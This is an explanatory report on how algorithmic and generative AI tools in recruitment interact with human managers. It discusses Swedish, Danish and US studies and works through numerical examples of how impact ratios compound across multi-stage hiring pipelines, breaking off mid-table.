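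In an interview for Nordic Labour Journal's *AI in recruitment*, Moa Bursell described a hiring process used mostly for checkout and warehouse jobs. Applicants filled in a questionnaire about mandatory requirements and took a personality test, and some also took a problem-solving test. An algorithm calculated how well each person met the requirements and listed those who qualified. Recruiting managers then chose whom to interview from the list.

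People with non-European-sounding names did no worse on the tests than other applicants, and the list included them in proportion to their share of applicants. The managers then rejected a disproportionate number of them, but invited women in proportion to their numbers on the list.

A fair shortlist can still lead to unequal interviews. Suppose 200 people apply, 60 of them with non-European-sounding names. The algorithm shortlists 50 people, including 15 of the 60, so it selects a quarter of each group and has an impact ratio of 1. The managers then invite 2 of those 15 (13%) and 10 of the other 35 (29%), an impact ratio of 0.47. Someone who audited only the algorithm would miss this disparity.

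Bursell and Roumbanis attribute the fall in diversity primarily to an unintended interaction between people and the algorithm. This does not rule out some bias in the tool, but according to Bursell, the main loss occurred at the managers' stage. The introduction to the Nordic Labour Journal article makes it sound as though the algorithm was biased, because it states that the AI process "amplified existing patterns".

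Managers who use screening tools exercise what researchers call "meta-algorithmic judgment". Roumbanis (2025) explains in *On the present-future impact of AI technologies on personnel selection* that many experts now have to deal with an algorithm's assessment before they can move on with a decision. A manager who receives a list of 50 applicants from an algorithm, instead of 200 applications, has to judge the applicants and also work out, at least implicitly, what the algorithm has already settled and what is left to decide.

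The managers rejected many people the algorithm had approved, so this isn't automation bias in the usual sense. But the tool apparently still influenced whom they hired. The result was more diverse when managers controlled the whole process than when they only chose from the list. Prejudice alone doesn't easily explain that difference, since managers could presumably see applicants' names under the old process too.

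Bursell thinks managers may have created diversity by their own methods under the traditional process, even if these weren't the most meritocratic. They might, for example, have hired people whom current employees recommended, which could bring in diverse applicants if the workforce was diverse. A list of people who have all passed the same tests may also leave managers with little to separate them, so first impressions count for more. The study used only quantitative data, so it can't distinguish these explanations. The company also didn't assign the two processes at random, and an application that starts with a personality test may attract different people.

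*Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025) presents a theoretical model in which an algorithm must shortlist equal numbers of men and women, and a manager then hires the best people on the shortlist. The balanced shortlist also fails to increase diversity when the algorithm's evaluations correlate strongly with the manager's. Suppose 80 men and 20 women apply, with the same spread of ability, and the algorithm shortlists ten of each. The men come from the top eighth of their group and the women from the top half of theirs. Most of the hires will be men if the manager judges people much as the algorithm does, but the shortlisted men and women have similar chances if the manager looks for something unrelated to what the algorithm measures.

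This probably isn't what happened in Sweden, where the candidates managers rejected had scored as well as the rest. But in both cases, a shortlist's effect on diversity depends on who reads it. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* proposes an algorithm that picks candidates the manager would probably overlook but would still find competitive.

### A platform where recruiters chose more women than the AI did

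At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, human involvement seems to have had the opposite effect. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* analyses 58,765 vacancies that Jobindex recruiters worked on between April 2023 and July 2025. One of the two researchers worked for the company. For each vacancy, recruiters search a database of over 180,000 CVs for suitable people and contact about 23 on average.

The software shows recruiters 100 recommended candidates before they search. They can review the list and then search for more candidates, or skip it and search by hand from the start. Recruiters used the list for 37,070 vacancies and skipped it for 21,695. The search results don't show candidates' names, photos, dates of birth or gender. The researchers inferred gender from candidates' own earlier answers or from first names, a method that was almost always accurate in tests.

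Their measure is a gender ratio, the selection rate of the available women divided by that of the available men. It works like the impact ratio, but it rises above 1 when women have the higher rate. The table shows averages over the 27 months. The first row shows what the ratio would have been if the AI had contacted its own top candidates for each vacancy, in the same number as the recruiter actually contacted.

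| Candidates | Gender ratio |
|---|---|
| Top of the AI's list, all vacancies | 0.699 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Contacted by recruiters who used the list | 0.854 |
| – of these, found on the list | 0.791 |
| – of these, found by searching afterwards | 0.876 |

Recruiters contacted women at a higher relative rate than the AI would have, whether or not they used its list. The gender gap was also smaller among the people they contacted than among the CVs they saw. For recruiters who skipped the list, women's relative rate was 0.687 among the CVs that appeared on their screens and 0.813 among the people they contacted. The researchers suggest that closer scrutiny led to fairer choices, and that recruiters may have been aiming for a diverse shortlist, consciously or not.

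The paper concludes that people and AI together produce the fairest lists, "more than the sum of its parts". The difference between the averages, 0.854 and 0.813, is statistically significant, though the text gives it as 0.063 rather than 0.041. However, the recruiters chose when to use the AI's list, often based on the industry and how difficult the vacancy seemed. The main measure also compares all women in the database with all men, whatever their occupations, so a recruiter who fills many electrician jobs will have a low ratio even if they treat every woman fairly.

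The AI's own recommendations offer a rough way to adjust for this. Its top candidates had a ratio of 0.710 for vacancies where recruiters used the list, which implies a ratio of about 0.68 for the other vacancies, given the overall average of 0.699. So the AI's recommendations were already less skewed for the vacancies where recruiters looked at them. Recruiters who used the list raised the ratio by about 0.14 compared with the AI's choices for the same vacancies, and those who skipped it raised it by about 0.13. Most of the apparent benefit of combining recruiters and the AI may therefore come from which vacancies recruiters used the list for.

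When the researchers compared people within the same occupational category, men were over-represented among those contacted in about 85% of the 87 categories, so the mix of vacancies doesn't fully explain the overall shortage of women. The ratio was 0.59 for electricians, 0.73 for childcare (where women had 64% of the CVs) and 1.39 for executive management (where men had 75%).

### Why the recruiters didn't simply copy the AI's bias

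Participants in Wilson and colleagues' study followed biased recommendations closely, whereas Danish recruiters made a skewed list fairer. Researchers couldn't determine how the list affected the Danish recruiters, but differences between the two settings probably help explain the different results.

A recommendation has less influence when it is easy to ignore. The American participants had to choose from five people, while the Danish recruiters could search a whole database. The ratios in the table imply that even when the Danish recruiters used the list, only about a quarter of the people they contacted came from it.

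The absence of names and photos must also have helped, since the CVs in the American experiment signalled race. Danish recruiters could sometimes have guessed gender from the rest of a CV, but nothing on the screen prompted them to. The researchers suspect the algorithm's own skew dates from before September 2021, when recruiters still saw names and photos.

There is some sign that the AI influenced recruiters in Denmark too. The people they contacted from the list had a ratio of 0.791, slightly below the 0.813 for people contacted by recruiters who skipped it, even though the list seems to have been used for vacancies with less skewed recommendations. Recruiters who used the list may have corrected part of the bias and passed on the rest. The ratio improved to 0.876 in the search that followed. They may have been compensating for a list that looked unbalanced, or they may have already contacted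 the most suitable men on it, making a further search more likely to turn up the women it had missed.

Practice may also have contributed. Among recruiters who used the list, the ratio rose significantly over the 27 months, and the researchers suggest that these recruiters were learning the list's strengths and weaknesses. But the ratio for the AI's top recommendations also rose, although nobody retrained the model, so the CVs in the database may have changed. Differences between individual recruiters accounted for only 2.7% of the variation in the ratio.

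The Swedish and Danish results don't really conflict. Bursell found a loss at the managers' stage for people with non-European-sounding names but none for women, and the Danish study measured only gender. The Danish study also followed candidates only to the point of contact. Jobindex doesn't know whom its clients hired, so hiring managers could have undone any gain in fairness later. The candidates' replies don't suggest that greater fairness led to worse matches, as vacancies with a higher ratio got very slightly more positive responses, though 71% of the people contacted never replied.

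### How generative AI gets into a decision

Both tools pointed recruiters to particular people, but generative AI can also affect a decision before anyone has applied, by helping to define what a good candidate is. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 recruiting professionals in the United States for about an hour each between September and December 2025. The participants worked in eight sectors, in jobs ranging from talent acquisition specialist to chief executive, and their tools ranged from ChatGPT to software that records and summarises interviews.

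Interviews like these can reveal ways AI influences a decision that no log would record, but not how many decisions came out differently. Surati and colleagues overstate their findings when they write that generative AI exerts a "profound" influence on hiring, because they didn't compare any decision with one made without AI. The participants were also far from a random sample. The researchers wrote to 560 people on LinkedIn, 19 of whom took part, and accepted only people who had used generative AI in hiring. Recruiters who had tried it and given up long ago would not have qualified.

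The first way AI can influence hiring is by shaping the job criteria. One director of recruitment (participant P3) described using AI to find patterns among the people his team had been talking to. The software turned these patterns into an "ideal profile", then a job description, and then an interview plan. If those people were an unrepresentative group, the job criteria would reflect their peculiarities.

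Interview questions and rubrics (lists of points on which interviewers score each candidate) often come from the same process. P9, another director, has Gemini transcribe a conversation with the hiring manager, pick out its themes and produce questions and a rubric. After that, he said, "we don't have to do too much". But he also said his team had once used an AI-written rubric without reviewing it. The seventh item didn't belong, nobody had asked the candidates about it, and it led to inappropriate rankings.

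An item like that can determine who gets a job even if the AI never assesses a candidate. Suppose the food wholesaler's interviewers use ten items worth up to five points each, and one of them, experience of presenting to executives, is irrelevant for a graduate analyst. One candidate scores 36 on the nine relevant items and 1 on the irrelevant one. A weaker candidate scores 34 and 4, and wins by 38 points to 37. Because the interviewers gave all the points themselves, the employer's logs would contain no AI recommendation for anyone to agree or disagree with.

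Filtering is closer to the screening tools in the earlier experiments. P8, a senior recruitment specialist, uses an AI agent that approves about 15% of candidates, whom she then moves to an interview. P18, a talent acquisition specialist, uses an internal tool for initial screening so that unsuitable people don't waste her time. P21 asks ChatGPT for a percentage match between a CV and the job description. The evidence for filtering is thinner than for the other routes. It depends mainly on P8 and P18, and the paper's appendix lists "candidate filtering" among the software features that participants did not explicitly mention using.

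Finally, recruiters use AI to summarise interviews. P12 has a chatbot summarise a candidate's answers and puts the result in the file for the hiring manager. Full transcripts exist, but he said it was "very uncommon" for anyone to read them. P8 tells a bot which subject to summarise, such as experience with large corporate clients, and copies the summary into the candidate's scorecard. If a summary leaves out a candidate's best answer, a hiring manager who wasn't in the room would have to open the transcript to notice. This is the same kind of error of omission as the wholesaler's unread file, but it happens after the candidate has passed screening.

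### In control, but not checking

Surati and colleagues call generative AI an "invisible architect", because most of the people they interviewed felt that they alone made the decisions. The table compares what some of them said about control with how they described their work.

| Participant | On control | On using the AI |
|---|---|---|
| P5, director | The interview tool "doesn't make decisions" and only provides a transcript | Prompts it to pull out everything said on a subject such as pay |
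| P8, senior specialist | "I still feel I'm in control" | Can move people the bot has passed to interview "almost blindly" |
| P9, director | AI makes no "real decisions in hiring" | Has it draft criteria, questions and rubrics, which then need little work |
| P10, specialist | "I'm the deciding factor, right?" | Doesn't have to do anything more to process an interview after the AI has summarised it |
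| P18, specialist | The screening tool is "basically like a filter" | Doesn't necessarily double-check whom it removes |

Some of these pairs contradict each other less than the researchers imply. P8 said she was in control because she was responsible for the result and the bot followed her instructions. A manager who delegates work to a trusted assistant could say the same. But being responsible for a decision doesn't help anyone spot a mistake in it, and the applicants her bot rejected depended on it being right. P5's use of the transcript seems fairly harmless, as long as the tool finds everything the candidate said about pay.

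Not everyone deferred to AI. P10 said she didn't trust it at all for screening, and P14 didn't want it used in interviews. But participants differed on which tasks they would give to AI, and P21, who had one year of experience, couldn't think of any that she shouldn't.

The recruiters Roumbanis interviewed for his 2025 article were similarly confident about their role. All 24 named human bias and the inefficiency of traditional recruitment as the main reasons for using AI. Most thought it would never fully replace human judgement, though a handful expected it to take over the whole process soon. Both sets of interviewees may well be right that a person will keep making the final choice, but the American interviews suggest that this person could be relying on criteria and evidence that nobody has checked.

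### Pressure from employers and floods of applications

Some recruiters had little say in whether to use AI. P20 said her company was asking them to use it. P15's company planned to make using AI to be more productive a corporate goal for the following year, and managers had told every department to look for ways to do it. Others feared falling behind colleagues who closed vacancies faster, or thought that companies without AI would fail. These pressures can affect oversight, because a recruiter whose target is to use AI more and work faster with it has a reason not to spend time checking its output.

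Applicants' use of AI added to the pressure on recruiters. Recruiters described receiving many applications from people with no relevant background, such as salespeople applying to be content editors. P14 blamed tools that apply for jobs on people's behalf. The extra applications gave recruiters a reason to filter automatically, which in turn gives applicants who expect a filter a reason to let AI tailor their CVs to it.

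Many CVs now match the job description so well that recruiters distrust them. P22 treats a perfect match, or phrases in bold type, as a "yellow flag", and P18 said there was no such thing as a perfect candidate. A tool that scores how well CVs match the job description will put these applicants at the top. Applicants who tailor their CVs may therefore score well but put off the recruiter, while those who don't may never reach the recruiter. The study did not test whether recruiters can recognise AI-written CVs. Someone who used AI only to correct their English could raise the same suspicion as someone who made up their work history.

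One participant, P18, had seen colleagues at recruitment agencies use AI to improve candidates' CVs before sending them to clients. The candidates then disappointed in the interview.

### Back to gut feeling

Several recruiters said they relied more on "gut instinct" or "vibe checks" because they no longer trusted CVs and cover letters. Some also saw this as the part of their job that AI couldn't take over. P15 said she knew the "microculture" of each team and could tell who would fit in. P16 made a similar claim about her feel for candidates, but admitted it left a lot of room for bias.

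This outcome is awkward for employers who bought AI to make hiring more objective. P9 hoped it would get past his recruiters' biases and find people they hadn't thought of. P1, a chief executive, described a case where it did. She had been reluctant to hire an applicant because someone on her team already knew the person, but ChatGPT shortlisted the applicant, the take-home assessments were very good, and P1 hired her. Twenty-two interviews can't establish whether AI reduces bias overall, because that depends on how often it prompts a second look like this and how often it leads recruiters to fall back on their instincts.

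Hoffman and colleagues found that managers who more often overruled a job test hired people who left sooner, which gives some reason to worry about instinct. The Swedish data doesn't record why managers made their choices, so we can't tell whether they also relied on instinct when choosing from the algorithm's list. The American recruiters were reacting to AI-written applications, which may have had nothing to do with the Swedish managers' choices.

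### Loss of skill

Surati and colleagues found what may be an early form of the loss of practice that Bainbridge described in plant operators. P1 said she wasn't going to review CVs by hand, which she compared to reading a book. P18 used ChatGPT to write screening questions about technologies she didn't understand. She said she was "just reading from a prompter" and knew she would learn more from proper training. A recruiter in that position might not be able to tell when a candidate's fluent answer was wrong.

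Others had learned from AI. P15 used ChatGPT to write complicated Excel formulas and explain why they failed, and can now write some without help. P18 found that its plain-language explanations of new technologies helped her talk to candidates, who might hang up on a recruiter who mispronounced a technology's name. This may have made her better at discussing a technology but not at judging whether a candidate knows it.

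The evidence for a loss of skill is suggestive at best. Not wanting to read CVs is different from being unable to, and the researchers neither tested anyone's ability nor interviewed anyone twice. They also asked participants whether relying on AI had cost them skills, which may have prompted some of the examples. One participant, P18, supplied an unusually large share of the material, including much of what the paper reports on filtering, distrust of applications, loss of skill and high staff turnover. She blamed the turnover on AI, but an employer would have to check its records to know whether she was right.

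The concern is more convincing for junior recruiters, who may never acquire skills that their seniors are only neglecting. P9, who had 27 years in the profession, noticed the stray rubric item that his team had missed. Surati and colleagues recommend training in which recruiters must explain their gut feelings before they see any automated content. This resembles the decide-first designs that did little for accuracy in Langer and colleagues' experiment, but it could still be useful as practice. P21 was already trying to rely less on ChatGPT so that she could still do her job if she lost access to it.

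## Why the effect of one tool is hard to isolate when several are stacked

At the Swedish retailer, the algorithm produced a proportionate list, and the disparity appeared when managers chose from it. That pipeline had only two effects to separate, one from the algorithm and one from the human decision. Other employers use a questionnaire, a test, a ranking tool and an interview summary for the same vacancy. Testing each tool separately can then miss harm caused by the whole pipeline, or make a harmless tool look biased.

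### Three tools that pass and a pipeline that fails

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to a large firm. Three tools screen them in turn, and each passes 50% of the men and 42.5% of the women who reach it.

| | Men left | Women left | Impact ratio of this tool | Impact ratio so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 1,000 | 1,000 | – | – |
| After the questionnaire | 500 | 425 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
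| After the skills test | 250 | 181 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| After the video assessment | 125 | 77 | 0.85 | 0.61 |

The usual test in the United States is the four-fifths rule, which treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. All three tools pass this test, but the pipeline as a whole clearly fails because impact ratios multiply from stage to stage. Five tools that each just pass at 0.8 would have a combined ratio of 0.33. To keep a three-stage pipeline at 0.8, each stage would need a ratio of about 0.93.

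The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US agencies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines, employers should check the whole selection process first, then its parts if the whole shows adverse impact. This would catch the adverse impact in this pipeline, which a vendor testing only its own product would miss. The rule is also crude when numbers are small. If a manager interviews five men and five women and approves three men and two women, the ratio is 0.67, and approving one more woman would raise it to 1.

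The guidelines may soon be rescinded. They implement the law on disparate impact, which is discrimination through a practice that is neutral on its face but disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they adopt an unconstitutional reading of that law. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law, has sent the White House a proposal to rescind them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. But California, New York, New Jersey and Illinois have written disparate impact into state law, in some cases adopting the guidelines, according to Allen and Timko's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition*.

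Even with complete data on this pipeline, it is unclear how much of the gap to attribute to the skills test. The pipeline passes 48 fewer women than men. If the employer corrected only the skills test, so that women passed it at 50%, 14 more women would get through. If the employer had already corrected the other two tools, the same correction would add 19. The effects of correcting each tool alone add up to 41 women, but correcting all three adds 48.

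Whether the test made the disparity worse depends on which measure the employer uses. If the employer removes the test altogether, 250 men and 181 women get through the two remaining stages. The impact ratio improves from 0.61 to 0.72, but the gap in numbers grows from 48 people to 69.

### Two tools that reject the same people

Suppose 50 men and 50 women apply, and a CV filter and a questionnaire each reject the same 40 people, 10 men and 30 women.

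| Tools in use | Men who pass | Women who pass | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 50 | 1.0 |
| CV filter only | 40 | 20 | 0.5 |
| Questionnaire only | 40 | 20 | 0.5 |
| Both | 40 | 20 | 0.5 |

If an employer switches off only the CV filter for a month, the questionnaire will reject the same 40 people, so the employer will see no change and may conclude that the filter is harmless. Switching off only the questionnaire will lead it to the same conclusion about that tool. Switching off both would let the 40 people through and remove the disparity. If the questionnaire comes second, its log will show no rejections and no disparity, because it passes all 60 people who reach it.

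The Shapley value, a common accounting method, divides the 40 rejections between the tools by averaging each tool's effect over every order in which the employer could have added them. It assigns 20 to each. That may be a fair way to divide responsibility, but no experiment on these tools would find an effect of 20.

Complete overlap is an extreme case, but tools will tend to reject the same people if they use the same CV text, or if their developers trained them on the same employer's past decisions. Two tools that each reject 40% of applicants will together reject 40% if they reject the same people, 64% if their decisions are independent, and 80% if they never reject the same person.

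Overlap can also differ between groups. Suppose each tool, tested on all applicants, rejects 40% of men and 40% of women. If the two tools reject the same men but different women, 60% of men and 20% of women pass both. Each tool alone has an impact ratio of 1, but the combination has a ratio of 0.33. An employer could see this problem in the second tool's log, but not in the example with the same 40 people. So an employer needs to test each tool both on all applicants and on the people who actually reach it.

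### Testing a tool on the people who are left

Employers usually have data on a later tool only for applicants who passed the earlier ones. In a hypothetical pool of 100 men and 100 women, 40 of each would do the job well. A CV filter passes all the strong applicants but rejects more of the weak women than of the weak men. A video tool then rejects all the remaining weak applicants and eight of the strong women.

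| | Men | Women | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 100 (40 strong) | 100 (40 strong) | – |
| Passed the CV filter | 70 (40 strong) | 50 (40 strong) | 0.71 |
| Passed the video tool | 40 | 32 | 0.89, with women ahead |

The CV filter failed the four-fifths rule, while the video tool passed it, selecting 64% of the women and 57% of the men who reached it. But the filter didn't change who got through both stages, because the video tool would have rejected the same weak applicants. The video tool therefore caused the whole gap between men and women in the final outcome. Its selection rate was higher for women only because the filter had already removed most of the weak female applicants. An employer that replaced the filter and kept the video tool would not have closed the gap.

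A related problem arises when developers train a tool only on people who passed earlier stages. *Learning Fair Policies for Multi-stage Selection Problems from Observational Data* (2023) warns that a model trained on hired people may treat future applicants unfairly even if it met a fairness standard in training, because applicants are more varied than the people hired. The paper's method requires every kind of candidate to have some chance of passing each stage, and a strict knockout question violates that condition. If nobody without a driving licence has ever reached the food wholesaler's numerical test, no statistical method can determine from the wholesaler's data alone how such people would have scored.

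### People who adjust to the list

Managers often choose a fixed number of people rather than everyone above a standard. If the wholesaler removed its licence question, 25 more people would take the numerical test, but the hiring manager would still interview five, so any newcomer who got an interview would take someone else's place. Managers may also read a longer list less carefully, or look for different qualities when everyone on it has passed the same tests, as may have happened at the Swedish retailer. A tool's measured effect therefore includes the manager's reaction to its output, and another manager might react differently.

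Candidates can also change how they present themselves between stages, and *Sequential Strategic Screening* (2023) shows mathematically that this sometimes lets them pass a series of tests that they couldn't have passed all at once. They meet one test's criteria, then stop meeting them in order to pass the next. For example, someone might fill a CV with technical terms for a keyword filter, then play down the technical work in an interview for a management job. Reversing the two stages could change who gets through, even with the same tools and pass marks.

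The records are also often scattered. One vendor may hold the test scores and another the video assessments, while the employer's own system holds the final decisions. Jobindex, the Danish job portal, never learned whom its clients hired. A vendor in that position can calculate its tool's selection rates but can't tell whether a later stage reversed them.

### What the mathematics guarantees

Researchers on algorithmic fairness have tried to work out when fair stages guarantee a fair pipeline. Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Pipelines*, used a standard called equal opportunity, under which qualified people have the same chance of selection whatever their group. They allowed an employer to favour a minority group by a factor of 1 + ε at the interview stage and 1 + δ at the hiring stage. Under certain conditions, the advantages multiply:

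overall advantage for qualified minority applicants = (1 + ε)(1 + δ)

In their illustration, 90 majority and 10 minority applicants compete for 20 interviews and two jobs, and the same share of each group is qualified. If the employer makes minority applicants three times as likely as majority applicants to get an interview, it interviews 15 majority and 5 minority applicants, and the expected number of minority hires is 0.5. If it gives them the same advantage at the hiring stage instead, it interviews 18 and 2, and the expected number is still 0.5. Someone who had only the hiring figures couldn't tell which stage had made the difference.

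The multiplication depends on judging the interview stage by the final standard, whether someone can do the job. But an employer that screens CVs usually judges whether someone has a good CV. Bower and colleagues point out that a person may be able to do the job but have a bad CV because nobody taught them to write one.

Stages that are each fair on their own can produce an unfair result together. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and all of them could do it. In the first group, 90 have CVs that meet the interview criteria, and in the second only 60 do. The employer interviews everyone who meets the criteria and hires half of the interviewees from each group. Each stage treats the people who qualify by its own standard equally, but the employer hires 45 people from the first group and 30 from the second, so the second group's hiring rate is 0.67 times the first's.

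Dwork and Ilvento (2018) concluded in *Fairness Under Composition* that testing individual components without understanding the whole system isn't enough to tell whether the system is fair. Their main standard is individual fairness, which requires similar people to have similar chances, but they found comparable problems when fairness is measured by group averages.

Dwork and Ilvento give an example with two groups whose average chance of selection is 75%. Everyone in the medium-qualified group has a 75% chance, while half of the mixed group have a 100% chance and half have 50%. They consider someone who needs to succeed in at least one of two applications, but candidates in a hiring pipeline must usually pass every tool. If three tools select people with these same probabilities, independently of one another, 42% of the medium group and 56% of the mixed group pass all three. The medium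 group's pass rate is then 0.75 times the mixed group's, although the two groups' rates are equal for each tool when it is tested on everyone.

Another firm's software can also interfere with an employer's at the sourcing stage. Suppose an employer bids 80% of the time to show a job advert to each of two equally qualified people. A household-goods company that always outbids it targets one of them 50% of the time and the other 10%. The first person then sees the job advert 40% of the time and the second 72%. If the household-goods company mainly targets new mothers, the employer might respond by bidding more for women in general. Dwork and Ilvento show that this can balance the audience by sex while still leaving mothers out, which an employer would miss if it checked only for sex.

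Two tools that each favor one group can also produce equal outcomes when used in sequence. Blum, Stangl and Vakilian (2022), in *Multi Stage Screening*, studied how to give qualified people from every group the same chance of reaching a final interview. In one of their examples, the first tool passes three-quarters of qualified people in one group and half in the other, and the second tool does the reverse. If each group has 800 qualified applicants, 600 and 400 pass the first tool, and 300 from each group pass the second. For each tool, the lower pass rate among qualified people is 0.67 times the higher one, but the overall pass rate is the same for both groups.

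An employer could achieve equality at every stage by turning away a third of the favoured group each time, but it would then interview only 200 qualified people from each group instead of 300. Blum and colleagues prove that requiring equality at every stage needn't lower the share of interviewees who are qualified, though it can reduce the number of qualified people interviewed. They also find that if the employer can't take group membership into account, the best fair policy may be much worse, and sometimes means ignoring every test.

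Even a tool's usefulness depends on the other tools used with it. In another of their examples, half of all applicants are qualified, and a strict test passes half of the qualified people and nobody else. Two lenient tests each pass 99% of qualified people and 50% of the rest. The employer's score gives one-third weight to the share of qualified people who get through and two-thirds to the share of those getting through who are qualified. The table gives the scores for 100 qualified and 100 unqualified applicants.

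| Tests used | Qualified who pass | Unqualified who pass | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict test | 50 | 0 | 0.833 |
| One lenient test | 99 | 50 | 0.773 |
| Strict test and one lenient test | 49.5 | 0 | 0.832 |
| Both lenient tests | 98 | 25 | 0.858 |

If the employer has the strict test and one lenient test, it should use only the strict one. Once it buys the second lenient test, it should drop the strict one. So it can't rank the three tests by usefulness and keep the best.

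These results assume that someone's chance of passing a test depends only on their group and on whether they are qualified. They therefore don't cover two tools that make the same mistakes about the same people because they share data. The method also needs each test's pass rates for qualified and unqualified people in every group, which few employers could know. Tests may also be noisier for some groups than others. Cohen, Lipton and Mansour show in *Efficient Candidate Screening Under Multiple Tests and Implications for Fairness* (2020) that an employer then can't get equal outcomes by giving everyone the same number of tests and applying the same rule.

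### The order of the list

A tool that only sorts candidates rejects nobody, so it has no selection rate and the four-fifths rule can't be applied to it directly. But the wholesaler's recruiter read only the first 20 or so of 60 entries, so for the other 40 or so, the sorting had almost the same effect as a rejection. If the recruiter had read all 60 with equal care, the sorting might have had no effect.

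Alvarez, Mastropietro and Ruggieri (2023), in *The Initial Screening Order Problem*, studied this effect after working with the human-resources staff of a large European company. The staff chose how their software sorted candidates, for example by surname, and aimed to spend one minute on each application. Some read every application, while others stopped once they had enough candidates who met the minimum requirements.

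The researchers then simulated recruiters who had to choose 6 people from 120. A recruiter who stopped at the first six acceptable candidates often chose people almost as good as the best six, but rarely the same people. This was especially true when the pool was strong, because the recruiter then stopped early and might never reach the best candidate. Sorting candidates by a score even moderately related to quality nearly closed the quality gap between stopping early and reading everyone.

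Some of the simulated recruiters grew tired and judged later candidates less accurately. When strong candidates were rare, tired recruiters who read everyone could do worse than those who stopped early. Fatigue affected both groups equally on average because the order was unrelated to group, and a quota fixed each group's share of the places. An impact ratio would therefore not have revealed a problem, although two identical candidates could get different scores because of where they came in the order. The simulation assumes that fatigue builds up steadily and that recruiters never take a break, so it's better evidence that order can matter than of how large the effect is.

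Considering applicants one at a time can also give groups unequal chances of a job, even when the tool treats them equally. Khalili, Zhang and Abroshan (2021), in *Fair Sequential Selection Using Supervised Learning Models*, consider an employer that hires the first applicant its tool accepts. If the tool accepts every qualified person and nobody else, and there are three times as many qualified men as qualified women among the applicants, the job will go to a man 75% of the time.

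### A balanced shortlist and an unbiased manager

An unbiased manager can undo much of an earlier tool's effect. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, by Prasanna Parasurama and Panos Ipeirotis, shows this with a model of balanced shortlists. In the model, an algorithm scores each applicant, and a manager later scores each person on the shortlist. Both scores follow a normal distribution that is the same for men and women.

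The correlation between the two scores is θ. At θ = 0, the algorithm's score is no guide to the manager's, and at θ = 1 both rank everyone identically. Because fewer women apply, the algorithm needs a lower cut-off for women to balance the shortlist. The manager then applies one threshold to everybody:

P(hired) = P(algorithm's score > cut-off for that sex, and manager's score > common threshold)

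Suppose 700 men and 300 women apply, the algorithm shortlists 100 of each, and the manager hires 20 people. The table shows the expected results.

| θ | Men hired | Women hired | Impact ratio at the manager's stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 0.43 | about 12 | about 8 | about 0.7 |
| 1 | 14 | 6 | 0.43 |

At θ = 1, the manager hires the top 2% of all applicants, 14 of the 700 men and 6 of the 300 women. Those 20 people would have made the shortlist without any balancing. The lower cut-off adds women to the list, but the manager ranks the added women below everyone hired, so the balancing has no effect on hiring. At θ = 0, the lower cut-off doesn't affect the manager's scores, so women keep their half of the places.

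In the last row, a manager who applies the same standard to everyone still has an impact ratio of 0.43. Parasurama and Ipeirotis warn that employers may mistake such a drop for bias by the manager. That would be an easy mistake, because the women are rejected at the manager's stage.

The model also predicts that, for a given accuracy of the algorithm and the manager, hires are generally better when the two agree less, because they have more information between them when they look at different things. An employer that buys a tool because it picks the same people its managers would may therefore gain very little from it.

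#### Eight firms and 799,108 applicants

The researchers estimated θ from the records of eight American technology companies, covering 799,108 applicants and 3,608 job postings. An average posting attracted 233 applicants, of whom about 36 passed screening, seven got past the first interview and two received offers.

The records included decisions but no scores. The researchers therefore used CVs and job descriptions to train one language model to predict who passed the screening and another to predict whom managers then approved. Given one person who passed the relevant stage and one who didn't, the screening model would rank them correctly 83% of the time and the manager model 68%.

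Managers had seen only the applicants who passed screening, so the researchers gave more weight to those who had been unlikely to pass. An applicant with a 10% chance of passing counted as ten people, and one with a 50% chance counted as two. This corrects for the missing applicants only if screening was inconsistent enough that people like them sometimes passed.

The average θ was 0.43. For jobs where women were a minority of applicants, the researchers estimated that a balanced shortlist would raise women's share from 31% of applicants to 50% of the shortlist and 41% of the finalists. For engineering and technical jobs, they estimated a rise from 23% of applicants to 50% of the shortlist and 36% of the finalists.

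The paper treats engineering as a case where balancing works poorly because algorithms and managers select for the same hard skills. But θ was almost the same in engineering (0.45) as in sales and marketing (0.44). Engineering ended with the lowest share of women mainly because it started with the lowest, and its gain of 13 percentage points was the largest of any job category. Across individual postings, a higher θ did go with a lower share of women after balancing, as the theory predicts, but that share was also an estimate, not a count of people the firms hired.

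The real correlation may also be lower than 0.43. Both models used the same CVs, but a manager who has met the candidates has other information that neither model could use. If that information affects the manager's choices, the algorithm's scores will correlate less with the manager's actual judgements than with a model's predictions of them, and a balanced shortlist would work better than the estimates suggest.

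#### The complementary algorithm

The algorithm that Parasurama and Ipeirotis propose for finding overlooked candidates keeps the shortlist balanced and also ensures that the men and women on it have similar predicted scores from the manager. It can do this by adding women the manager would rate highly or, less appealingly, by shortlisting men the manager would rate lower.

The researchers compared this algorithm with six alternatives, including no constraint and an ordinary balanced shortlist. The algorithm produced the highest share of women among hires, with little loss of quality. Requiring the shortlist to match the applicant pool slightly reduced women's share, because women in the data were more likely than men to pass the screening.

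All of these gains are simulated. The researchers used a model trained on managers' past choices in place of real managers, and because the records had no data on job performance, they generated each candidate's "true quality" from random numbers with assumed correlations. The simulation shows that the method works if managers behave as the model predicts. Real managers might change their standards if they knew how the algorithm had chosen the shortlist, and the researchers note that some might resist a tool designed to disagree with them.

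### Comparisons that would isolate one tool

The easiest comparison is to run every automated tool on every applicant without acting on the extra scores. This would show whether two tools reject the same 40 people. It works for software that reads CVs, but applicants who would normally have been screened out would have to sit any later tests, and no employer will interview everyone.

To find out whether a tool changes who gets hired, the employer has to vary it at random, as some field experiments have done with one stage of hiring. When places are limited, the employer should randomize by vacancy rather than by applicant. For example, a vacancy might have ten interviews, normally split evenly between two halves of the applicants. If the employer switches off a filter for one half, that half might get six interviews and the other four. The difference is two, but only one interview has moved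 from one half to the other. Switching the filter on or off at random for whole vacancies avoids counting that interview twice.

| Question | Comparison | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
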